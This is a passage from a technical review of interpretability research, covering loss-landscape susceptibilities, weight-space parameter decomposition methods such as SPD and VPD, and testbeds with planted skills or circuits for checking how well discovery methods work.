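Wang and Murfet used the principal component linked to induction to choose which tokens to reweight when training the 3-million-parameter model. Giving more weight to the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also suppressed the "fin" of spacing tokens and produced a similar one for delimiters.

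This is better evidence than a coherent list of samples, because the measurements predicted the outcome of a new training run. But adding repeated text would probably speed up induction anyway. The susceptibilities would have to work better than a simple rule, such as choosing tokens that complete a repeated pair, to show that they matter.

A second experiment used a task with two known solutions. A small transformer had to classify strings of brackets, and two rules both fitted the training data perfectly. The "Nested" rule accepts only properly nested brackets, while "Equal-Count" accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second rule but not the first. (Turing machines offer another case where the algorithm is known, and Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) apply susceptibilities to them in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*.)

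Wang and Murfet measured how each training sample affected the local learning coefficient of each solution. This number is low if many nearby weight settings work equally well. When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient. Raising the coefficient of the unwanted solution should therefore make training less likely to find it. The samples whose effects differed most between solutions were strings that were almost nested or almost equal in number. Retraining on data chosen this way changed how many models learned each rule.

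The theory describes a posterior, while ordinary training follows a single path. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two is a hypothesis. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) similarly points out that a susceptibility is an average over the posterior and does not measure what happens when training continues. The patterning experiments partly address this because they retrain the models. However, the bracket experiment requires knowing both solutions beforehand, so it tests the measure without discovering a mechanism.

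In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. The model was based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. They computed how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on the easy, normal and hard parts of a benchmark. In the hard part, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one.

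Retraining with new weights raised accuracy on the hard part from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The same benchmark defined the target and helped select the settings, so the improvement may be partly specific to it. On easy safety questions that the model should answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed this.

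This shows that susceptibilities for single samples can be useful in a model with billions of parameters. But the observables were benchmark losses that people had chosen, not responses of the model's components. The experiment didn't search for unknown mechanisms, so it doesn't show whether clustering works at this size.

### A comparison with a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) also study a larger model, Pythia-1B, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They test a basic assumption behind susceptibilities, that the shape of the loss around a component's weights reflects the component's role in a mechanism. They do not compute or cluster susceptibilities.

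They began with a chosen task, closing nested brackets, and found a circuit of 26 components using ablation, patching and probes rather than the loss geometry. When they removed the directions that represent the open brackets from the components that write those directions, accuracy on held-out strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

Fisher information describes how quickly the model's predictions change as a component's weights move. It was summed over all directions and compared with the effect of ablating the component, for all 144 attention heads and MLP layers at 154 checkpoints. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51.

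Most of this agreement came from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation results with the median for all components, the correlation was still 0.50. A different measure, based on slightly scaling a component's output up or down, followed the component's ablation effect much more closely. But scaling an output down is a partial ablation, so the closer agreement is less surprising.

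The combined Fisher information of the eight heads in the first layer correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). The heads can replace one another, so measuring them separately misses what they do as a group. Susceptibilities also vary one component at a time and could miss shared mechanisms for the same reason.

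The most relevant result for susceptibilities is that SGLD, under standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws were no longer small variations on the trained model. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to preserve the predictions left the loss with almost no influence on the draws. Such draws are close to the Gaussian noise that gave Gordon and colleagues fewer and less varied clusters. Ji and colleagues avoided both problems by using only draws that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

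Their study suggests another reason why Gordon and colleagues may have found fewer clusters as models grew, although it doesn't extend susceptibility clustering to a larger model. The evidence is indirect because it comes from one model and a bracket task. At the final checkpoint, the agreement between loss geometry and ablation effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit. Researchers could find out whether sampling explains the missing clusters by measuring how far the draws move the weights and predictions in each of the six models that Gordon and colleagues used.

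## Decomposing the weights into mechanisms first

The quanta method, POLCA and susceptibility clustering all begin by sorting text samples into groups, and researchers then have to find the mechanisms behind each group. Parameter decomposition instead splits a trained model's weights into parts first, then works out which inputs need each part. A token can need several parts at once, so the method can in principle handle polygenic samples.

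Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They argue that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so a mechanism should be a set of weight values, and the mechanisms should sum to the original weights. For example, even if a model's knowledge that the sky is blue involves neurons scattered over several layers, one set of weight values should store it, and removing those values should make no difference on text about something else.

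Researchers still have to run the model on text to learn where to split the weights, but the text can be a broad sample of the training data. They don't have to name a behaviour, write contrastive pairs or supply correct answers, because the goal is to reproduce the model's own outputs.

### Four requirements and a small matrix

The later versions of the method have four requirements:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
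2. On any one input, the model needs only a few of them.
3. The others can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

These papers call the first requirement faithfulness, but it is stricter than the faithfulness score for circuits because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

Take a layer that multiplies its input by the matrix W = [3 1; 1 2], with a semicolon between the rows. Suppose the input is always either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the output is either (3, 1) or (1, 2). One way to split W is by columns:

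A = [3 0; 1 0] and B = [0 1; 0 2]

On the input (1, 0), A gives (3, 1) and B gives (0, 0), so B can be removed. On (0, 1), A gives (0, 0) and can be removed instead. Each component also has rank one, so it reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output.

Splitting W by rows also gives two rank-one matrices that add up to W, [3 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 2]. But for the input (1, 0), the first matrix produces the 3 in the output and the second produces the 1, so every input needs both matrices.

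The third requirement rules out another kind of false part. Suppose a decomposition also contains a matrix Q and its negative, −Q. The parts still add up to W, and removing both Q and −Q doesn't change the output. But removing only Q does change it, so the pair can't count as unneeded.

Training turns the requirements into a loss, which in a simplified form is

L = L_sum + β₁ · L_recon + β₂ · L_few

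- L_sum is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- L_recon is the difference between the original output and the output when each component c is multiplied by a number between g_c and 1.
- L_few is Σ |g_c|^p, where p is a positive number.

The value g_c is the causal importance of component c on the current input. At g_c = 1 the component has to stay at full strength, and at g_c = 0 it can have any strength from zero to full.

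If A were 10% too small, L_sum would be (0.3² + 0.1²)/4 = 0.025. On the input (1, 0), A needs an importance of 1 and B can have 0, so L_few is 1, compared with 2 for the split by rows. If training also gave A an importance of 0, L_few would fall further, but A might then be multiplied by 0.5, which would change the output from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), a squared error of 2.5. The fourth requirement needs no term here because A and B already have rank one.

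### Why shorter descriptions are better

Braun and colleagues derive their requirements from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the shortest one. They want the description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input to be short, on average, over the training data. Listing what every neuron does would describe the network accurately but at unnecessary length.

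Their ideal measure of length is the total rank of the matrices in the components that an input needs. If W is a single component, the length is 2 for every input. Splitting W by columns reduces the length to 1, while splitting it by rows leaves it at 2.

The shortest description depends on the data as well as the weights. If the inputs to the same layer were always mixtures such as (1, 2) and (2, 1), every input would need both columns of W, and splitting W would not shorten the description. Two parts that always work together therefore count as one, even if a person would describe them as doing different jobs. If the sample of text leaves out some situations, the decomposition could also merge mechanisms that the model uses separately in those situations.

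### Attribution-based decomposition

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gives every component a value for each weight in the network. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, then trains the sum of the k most important components to reproduce the network's output. To keep components simple, APD penalises their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its separate directions.

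Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them, which works because few inputs are active at a time. Each of the five columns in its weight matrix is needed only when the corresponding input is active, so the columns are the expected mechanisms. Singular value decomposition cannot find all five, because it returns at most two components for a matrix of rank two.

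APD found all five. The average cosine similarity between each column and its closest component was 0.998, although the components were only 89% as long as the columns. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten hidden units, the figures were 0.996 and 94%. Braun and colleagues suspect that the components were shorter because the simplicity penalty conflicted with the need to reproduce the output.

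Another network had only 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each function had to share neurons with others. APD found a component for each function, even when the neurons were divided between two layers. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed only slightly. However, some components also helped compute a second function, and this was more common in the two-layer network.

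APD would be hard to use on a language model. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance. Decomposing even the network with five inputs was "very brittle".

### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents and stores each one as two vectors. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so SPD can find five parts in a matrix of rank two.

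SPD also replaces the gradient scores and the fixed k with a very small neural network for each subcomponent, which predicts the subcomponent's causal importance on the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between that importance and 1, as in L_recon above, so training tries many combinations of partial ablations. Even subcomponents with zero importance are partly active most of the time, which lets training correct a wrong prediction. The penalty applies to the importances rather than the weights, so it doesn't shrink the subcomponents.

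On the networks with 5 and 40 inputs, the cosine similarity rose to 1.000, and the lengths were 99% and 101% of the correct ones. Bushnaq and colleagues then added an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, to the middle of each network. Methods that reward sparse activity can keep splitting such a matrix into narrower pieces for particular inputs. APD failed on these networks. In the smaller one, SPD found five subcomponents for the input matrix and two for the 2-by-2 identity, although it could have used many more.

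SPD also contradicted an APD result on the network with 100 functions. APD had split the MLP layer's output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are necessary for nearly every input, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50. They attribute the APD result to a badly chosen k.

But they had not been sure beforehand of the right answer for this matrix, so the experiment can't fully confirm the new answer. With a stronger importance penalty, SPD also split the matrix into about one subcomponent per function. Bushnaq and colleagues reject that setting because the importances fell well below 1 and the outputs became less accurate. This is a sensible test, and researchers could use it on models whose mechanisms are unknown, but SPD's answer also depends on choosing the right setting.

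In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to text by letting a subcomponent's importance depend on other tokens in the sequence. They tested it on a two-layer model that could do its task only with an induction head. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which copies the token. Unlike gradient clustering, SPD could handle induction, and most of the mechanism it found was the same for every token. However, induction was the model's only task, so SPD did not have to separate it from anything else.

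### A language model in 10,000 pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the first decomposition of a complete language model. Its method, VPD ("adversarial parameter decomposition"), makes three main changes to SPD.

Most importantly, VPD searches for the most damaging ablations as well as trying random ones. Suppose the method treats 100 subcomponents as unneeded, but half of them raise a token's logit by 0.1 and the other half lower it by 0.1. The effects of random ablations mostly cancel out, so the error stays small. Removing only the 50 that raise the logit would lower it by 5. VPD uses gradients to look for such combinations, then trains the decomposition to withstand them.

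It also adds a penalty on how often the model needs each subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some rank-one subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along their direction or against it. If the model fully needs a subcomponent at n token positions, the new penalty is proportional to n · log₂(1 + n). This is about 16.8 for one subcomponent needed at six positions, but 12 in total for two subcomponents needed at three positions each. The ordinary importance penalty is 6 in both cases, so only the new penalty favors splitting the subcomponent in two.

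For each matrix, VPD puts any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents into a leftover component, so all the parts add up exactly to the original weights. VPD always treats the leftover as unneeded, which discourages training from putting anything useful there.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, or 28 million without the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of The Pile. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and 9,972 subcomponents were in use at the end. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

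The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model without the leftover. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains active | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random partial ablation of unneeded ones | 2.84 | 27% |
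| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the needed subcomponents therefore raises the loss by 0.23, about as much as stopping training after 12% of the compute would. This is a large drop in performance for an account that is supposed to contain everything the model uses on an input. Replacing a single layer with the GPT-4 autoencoder reduced performance about as much, but the two models differ so much in size that the comparison means little.

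The decomposition also only partly satisfies the third requirement. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, where 0 would mean identical predictions. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the output had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. They may be right, but "any combination" then means any combination that a limited search can find, and researchers have to justify the limit.

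### What the pieces do

To check whether the subcomponents are coherent, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to find the odd one out among several passages that needed a particular subcomponent and one that didn't. After they excluded importances below 0.1, subcomponents did about as well as features from transcoders trained one layer at a time. With each method's usual training objective, VPD also reproduced the original model more accurately than transcoders for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, although VPD's results depended less on the test objective.

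A more distinctive result is that the number of parts VPD uses depends little on the number available. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available subcomponents, the number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count than before, and accuracy hardly changed. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. Training discourages VPD from splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because partial ablation would often turn on several copies at once and make the output too large. The model and the loss therefore largely determine the number of parts, unlike in the quanta method.

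Subcomponents can also span several attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on more than 96% of tokens, and together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. A circuit with heads as its nodes would have split this mechanism across several nodes.

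### Reconstructing gradients from a few directions

A related method decomposes gradients instead of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, take two samples at random and compute how each weight would change the difference between the model's two outputs. Their method, L3D, learns a set of weight directions from which it can rebuild these gradients using only a few directions at a time:

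g ≈ V_out · top(V_in · g)

Here V_in measures how strongly each direction contributes to the gradient g, "top" keeps the strongest contributions in the batch and sets the others to zero, and V_out turns the result back into a gradient.

L3D can represent a sample with gradient (1, 1) exactly by using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) together. With only one of them, the relative error would be 1/√2, or about 71%. L3D is therefore close to gradient clustering for polygenic samples. Each group also comes with a direction that researchers can test by moving the weights along it.

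Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks. In one, each of ten outputs was a weighted sum of ten inputs, with only five hidden units between them. L3D found a direction for each input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%, and the weights calculated from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). In a deeper network that squares five numbers, L3D again found one direction per input, but the error was 32%, probably in part because the settings allowed an average of only half a direction per sample.

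Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using 100 directions. One direction mainly affects the prediction of "a" after "Once upon", and another affects "you" after "Thank". These resemble the single-token quanta clusters. A more general direction affects the noun after "the", such as "hospital" after "They went to the" or "couch" after "under the". They picked these examples, but judged most of the other directions interpretable too. The reconstruction error for the gradients was 40%.

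L3D's directions don't have to add up to the weights, so they don't fully decompose the model. Gradients also describe only small changes. In the squaring network, moving the weights along one direction mainly affected the relevant output, but larger movements began to affect other outputs. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large models have more parameters than they need, and acknowledge that some mechanisms may not show up in gradients.

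### Decomposing only what a chosen text needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have applied the method to only a few inputs. Christensen and Smith used SPD on GPT-2 small with just two sentences, one ending with the fact that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Removing the directions of a few subcomponents in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport.

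Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, object that such narrow data leaves the subcomponents undetermined in every direction that the two sentences don't use, so removing a subcomponent could have unpredictable effects on other text. They therefore train on the chosen text and ordinary text together, and add a catch-all component for whatever the chosen text doesn't need. The method keeps the catch-all on for ordinary text but ablates it on the chosen text, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output there without it.

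In the network with 100 functions, targeting three of the inputs recovered exactly three mechanisms in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer language model from the VPD experiments. They found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the compute needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but not on other languages, where the divergence was at least 2.

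In a further experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a 12-layer model that completes two lines of Python as "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they exchanged the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model instead produced "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that these subcomponents carry the two associations, because training never rewarded the ability to swap them. But the researchers point out that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

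These savings depend on a person once again choosing the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey still call the method unsupervised because it needs no contrastive pairs or measure of the behaviour, and because researchers learn what the task is by reading the components. But collecting CSS files determines in advance which mechanisms the search can find. Everything else stays in the catch-all, so the method doesn't produce the full inventory of mechanisms that made decomposing the weights attractive. Using a cluster of text from an unsupervised method instead would avoid naming a behaviour, but would bring in any errors in the clustering.

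### Settings and cost

In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that SPD was much less sensitive to its settings than APD, because the strength of the importance penalty needs less precise tuning than k. They say any penalty above zero would be enough under ideal conditions. In practice, as with the 100-function network, the strength of the penalty can still determine whether a matrix counts as one part or a hundred. Results for the networks with two and three layers also varied with the random seed. VPD has five loss terms to balance. Bushnaq and colleagues provide a recipe for tuning them but are "not confident" that their choices are optimal.

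The amount of compute required is also still a problem. The largest full decomposition covers 28 million parameters outside the embeddings, and the 12-layer model in the targeted experiment has 85 million. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle the largest language models. They suggest that targeted runs could help researchers improve the full method faster, because each experiment would take less compute.

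### Real parts or convenient ones

Decomposing the same model again can produce different subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that across decompositions of the four-layer model with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match was only about 0.5, far below the near-perfect agreement in the toy models. Some of this variation may be harmless, because subcomponents that always work together, like the 50 in the output matrix, can be rewritten in other ways without changing their sum. But an individual subcomponent is not necessarily a fixed part of the model. Targeted runs on the two Python prompts agreed more closely.

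Measuring simplicity by rank also makes assumptions about what a part looks like. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that both APD and SPD favour mechanisms within a single layer, and suggest looking for losses that favour them less. A low-rank part can also do more than one job, which is why VPD needed the extra penalty on frequency.

Redundant mechanisms are another difficulty. If either of two parts could produce the right answer alone, marking one as needed is enough to reproduce the output whatever happens to the other, so the importance penalty favours marking only one. The backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small could be missed in a similar way. Vigouroux and Sharkey raise this problem for their own method, where the second part could be absorbed into the catch-all, and say nobody has solved it for full decompositions.

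Finally, rank-one pieces are not whole mechanisms, since a mechanism may have a higher rank or span several layers. In the toy models, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the pieces by hand, using the known answers. When the answers are unknown, the obvious rule is to group pieces that are necessary on the same inputs, but this can be difficult because the pieces of one mechanism may not all be active together. In the induction model, 11 subcomponents shared the single job of copying the token, but only about five were active at a time.

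The 2026 paper introduces an automatic procedure that merges subcomponents according to description length. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it, because they found most subcomponents interpretable without it. Interpreting subcomponents without merging them is enough to explain a particular prediction, but it leaves the inventory of mechanisms incomplete. The 9,972 rank-one subcomponents could form far fewer mechanisms.

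## Testing discovery methods on models with known skills

Nobody knows how many mechanisms the 9,972 subcomponents of the decomposed language model form, so researchers have no correct answer to check their results against. They also have none for the clusters they found using gradients, training history and susceptibilities. In most cases they judged a cluster by reading its samples and asking whether they shared a theme.

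That is weak evidence, partly because clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data has none. If k is 400, k-means will sort random numbers into 400 groups. Algorithms that set the number of clusters automatically can have the same problem. When Gordon and colleagues removed the loss from their sampling distribution, they still found 288 clusters.

Readers also choose the theme after seeing the samples. Suppose a reader looks at five random samples and accepts any theme that fits at least four of them. A theme that applies to 30% of all text will pass about 3% of the time. But if the reader can think of 50 independent themes this common, the chance that at least one passes is about 79%. A language model that labels clusters also chooses the theme after seeing the samples, and probably has more themes to choose from.

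A better test uses a model whose skills the experimenter already knows. The experimenter also needs to know which skill each sample depends on and, ideally, which parts of the network carry it out. Planting skills in the training data lets the experimenter know the skills and the samples that depend on them, but training still determines how the network implements each skill. To know which parts are involved, the experimenter has to build the mechanisms into the network directly.

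### Multitask sparse parity

The standard testbed for planted skills is multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem from the 2023 quanta paper. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, divided into control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of bits in that subset are on, and 0 otherwise.

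Take a small version with four control bits and eight task bits:

control bits 0100, task bits 10110101

Suppose the second control bit is on, and subtask 2 uses task bits 1, 4 and 7, which are 1, 1 and 0. Their sum is 2, which is even, so the answer is 0. If the third control bit were on instead, and subtask 3 used bits 3, 4 and 6, the sum would be 3, which is odd, so the answer would be 1. The network is trained only on the inputs and answers, so it has to learn which bits each subtask uses. The values of any two of the three bits don't help predict the answer, because the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even.

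Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each depending on three of 100 task bits. The frequency of subtask i was proportional to i^−1.4, which corresponds to α = 0.4. The most common subtask makes up about a third of the data and is about 6,000 times as common as the rarest. Networks learned each subtask suddenly and at different times, so the problem would also suit methods that use training history.

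The experimenter knows the correct subtask for every input, but not how the network computes it. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) treats each subtask as a separate function and measures how strongly a network has learned it by correlating that function with the network's output. This measurement describes what the network can do but doesn't locate the neurons responsible.

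To test QDG, their gradient clustering method, Michaud and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and ran QDG on 10,000 inputs that the network answered almost perfectly. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks. But the distribution of cluster sizes had the wrong slope, and they did not report how many inputs were clustered with others from the same subtask.

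QDG will probably split each subtask in two, because the gradient at the network's output points one way when the answer is 0 and the opposite way when it is 1. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and inputs of 0 and 1, nothing else in the dot product of two gradients can change its sign. Cosine similarity is therefore never positive between samples with different answers, even within a subtask, and never negative between samples with the same answer, even across subtasks. The resulting groups would resemble the language-model clusters in which most samples shared an output token.

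The slope can't reveal such a split. If every group breaks into two equal halves, sizes halve and ranks double, so the slope on logarithmic axes stays the same. A test that uses the known labels must score the groups themselves.

### Scoring the groups

A common choice is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by looking at every pair of samples. Let N be the number of pairs, A the number that share a skill, B the number that share a cluster, and S the number that share both. If the clusters kept their sizes but their members were random, S would be AB/N on average. The index is

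ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

It is 1 when the clusters match the skills exactly and 0 on average for random clusters. It can also be negative.

Suppose samples 1 to 4 need one skill and samples 5 and 6 need another. Six samples form 15 pairs. Six pairs share the first skill and one shares the second, so A = 7. The table gives the index for five possible clusterings:

| Clusters | B | S | ARI |
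|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 3 | 3 | 0.44 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 6 | 4 | 0.32 |
| All six together | 15 | 7 | 0.00 |
| Each sample alone | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The second row splits the first skill in half. AB/N is 7 × 3 / 15 = 1.4, so the index is (3 − 1.4) / (5 − 1.4) = 0.44. Each of the three clusters contains only one skill, and a person reading them would find them all coherent. But the index is less than half its maximum, because four of the seven pairs that share a skill are in different clusters.

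On multitask sparse parity, a method that split each of the 500 subtasks exactly in half by answer would score about 0.63. Whether the lower score is fair depends on what counts as a skill. If the network uses different neurons for odd and even sums, the split could reflect its mechanisms better than the planted labels do.

The index also gives little weight to rare skills. With the frequencies from 2023, about 80% of pairs that share a subtask come from the most common one, so a method could mix up hundreds of rare subtasks and still score well. Sampling the same number of inputs from each subtask would fix this, but would also remove the imbalance that makes rare skills hard to find in ordinary text.

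### Samples that need several skills

Multitask sparse parity differs from language in that every sample depends on exactly one skill. Its losses on individual samples are also close to either zero or chance, whereas language models' losses are spread over a wide range.

In the compositional version by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, several control bits can be on at once. The subsets of task bits don't overlap, and the answer is the parity of all the bits in the subsets whose control bits are on. Suppose the first and third control bits are on, subtask 1 uses task bits 1 to 3, and subtask 3 uses bits 7 to 9. If the task bits are 110010100, the bits for subtask 1 add up to 2 and those for subtask 3 add up to 1. The total is 3, which is odd, so the answer is 1.

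Minniti and colleagues built a hierarchical version in which each task combines its own parity with the answer to a parent task using NAND, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. A network that can compute neither input can do no better than predict 1 with probability 3/4, which gives a loss of about 0.81 bits. Once it learns the task's own parity, it can predict the answer with certainty whenever that parity is 0. When the parity is 1, the answer depends on the parent and is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits.

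In an experiment with 32 such tasks that shared one parent, the loss on one task leveled off near 0.5 bits, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity. A sample from this task is polygenic, and its parts are known. A method like POLCA should be able to find both drops and group the second with the drops on other tasks that need the same parity.

The tasks in both papers were designed to study how networks learn, not to score clustering methods. Minniti and colleagues do have a method for recovering quanta from checkpoints, and they apply it to a transformer that writes numerals as English words. People know the rules of English number names, but the transformer may have learned different ones.

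The adjusted Rand index isn't suitable for these samples because it allows only one label per sample. Treating every combination of skills as a separate group would penalise a method that correctly linked a sample to both of its skills. It would be better to score each skill separately by finding its best-matching group, then measuring what share of the samples in that group need the skill and what share of all the samples that need the skill are in that group.

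### The right groups and the right components

A method could recover every planted group and still reveal nothing about where in the network the skills are. A program that read only the control bits would score a perfect 1 on multitask sparse parity without using the network. QDG does use the network, but it returns a list of samples rather than the skills' locations.

The groups don't determine the components either. Computing the parity of three bits takes at least two hidden neurons, so if the 500-neuron network learned more than 250 subtasks, some of them must have shared neurons, even though the subtasks are completely separate in the data. In the compositional networks, two skills shared neurons to different degrees depending on the random seed, so networks with the same planted skills differed internally.

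A discovery method might find the right neurons but report two skills as one when both use all of those neurons. The correct answer then depends on whether the researcher wants a list of the model's skills or of its parts. Researchers can test a list of skills by planting known skills in the model, but to test a list of parts they need a network whose parts someone has specified.

### Transformers with known circuits

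One way to get a model with known skills is to compile it from a program. Tracr does this by turning programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. The programmer knows which attention head or MLP layer carries out each step because the compiler assigned the step to it.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that these transformers are too unlike trained ones to be a fair test. The weights and activations of these transformers are mostly zero, and no two of their features share a direction. A method might do well on them just by finding the nonzero components.

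Gupta and colleagues instead train a transformer to follow a known program internally. Suppose the program adds its first two inputs and multiplies the sum by the third. On (1, 2, 5) it gives 3 × 5 = 15. On (4, 4, 1) the sum is 8, and using that sum in the first run would give 8 × 5 = 40. The researchers choose beforehand which component should hold the sum. They then train the transformer to answer 40 when that component's activation on the first input is replaced with its activation on the second.

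The method never tests the components that have no role in the program, so the transformer could pass every test even if some of them also influence the answer. The researchers therefore added a second penalty. They replaced the activations of these components with those from a different input and penalised any change from the right answer. They trained the 16 main models until they passed both tests on every validation example.

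InterpBench contains 86 of these models. All but one follow Tracr programs, and the last follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Compared with Tracr models, their weights are much more like those of ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks. Removing the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds also had effects on accuracy closer to those in ordinary transformers. The models therefore resemble small transformers trained on one task, which are still very different from language models.

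Subnetwork probing learns which components of a model can be removed. On the main 16 models, ACDC clearly outperformed the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, but plain EAP, which uses a single gradient, did poorly. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand did not show as clear a difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

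All these methods start from a chosen task. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so researchers can't use it to test whether a method separates one skill from another. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because a model with one task has too few features for any to overlap.

### Whether planted circuits predict results on language models

Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench approach to train their own transformer with a known indirect-object circuit. They tested the methods on both this model and language models, so the methods can be compared on planted and natural circuits for the same task.

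For the planted circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Nobody knows the true edges in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5, so the score for those models is how far the circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. The best possible score there is 0.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (lower is better) |
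|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ablating each edge directly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Plain EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ablating each edge directly gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit. EAP-IG and information flow routes found the planted edges equally well, but only EAP-IG did well on the language models.

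The methods' ranking on the planted circuit predicted their ranking moderately well on Qwen but poorly on GPT-2. Across the ten methods in the full comparison, excluding the random baseline, the rank correlation with the planted circuit was about 0.65 for Qwen and about zero for GPT-2. Without direct ablation, the GPT-2 correlation was about 0.35.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scores. One measures whether a method found the right edges, and the other measures whether its circuit reproduces the behaviour. These results can differ when several circuits work equally well. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for direct ablation because it is slow. The correlations are rough because there is only one planted circuit, but they give little reason to choose a method for language models based on a toy result alone.

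### Susceptibilities of known programs

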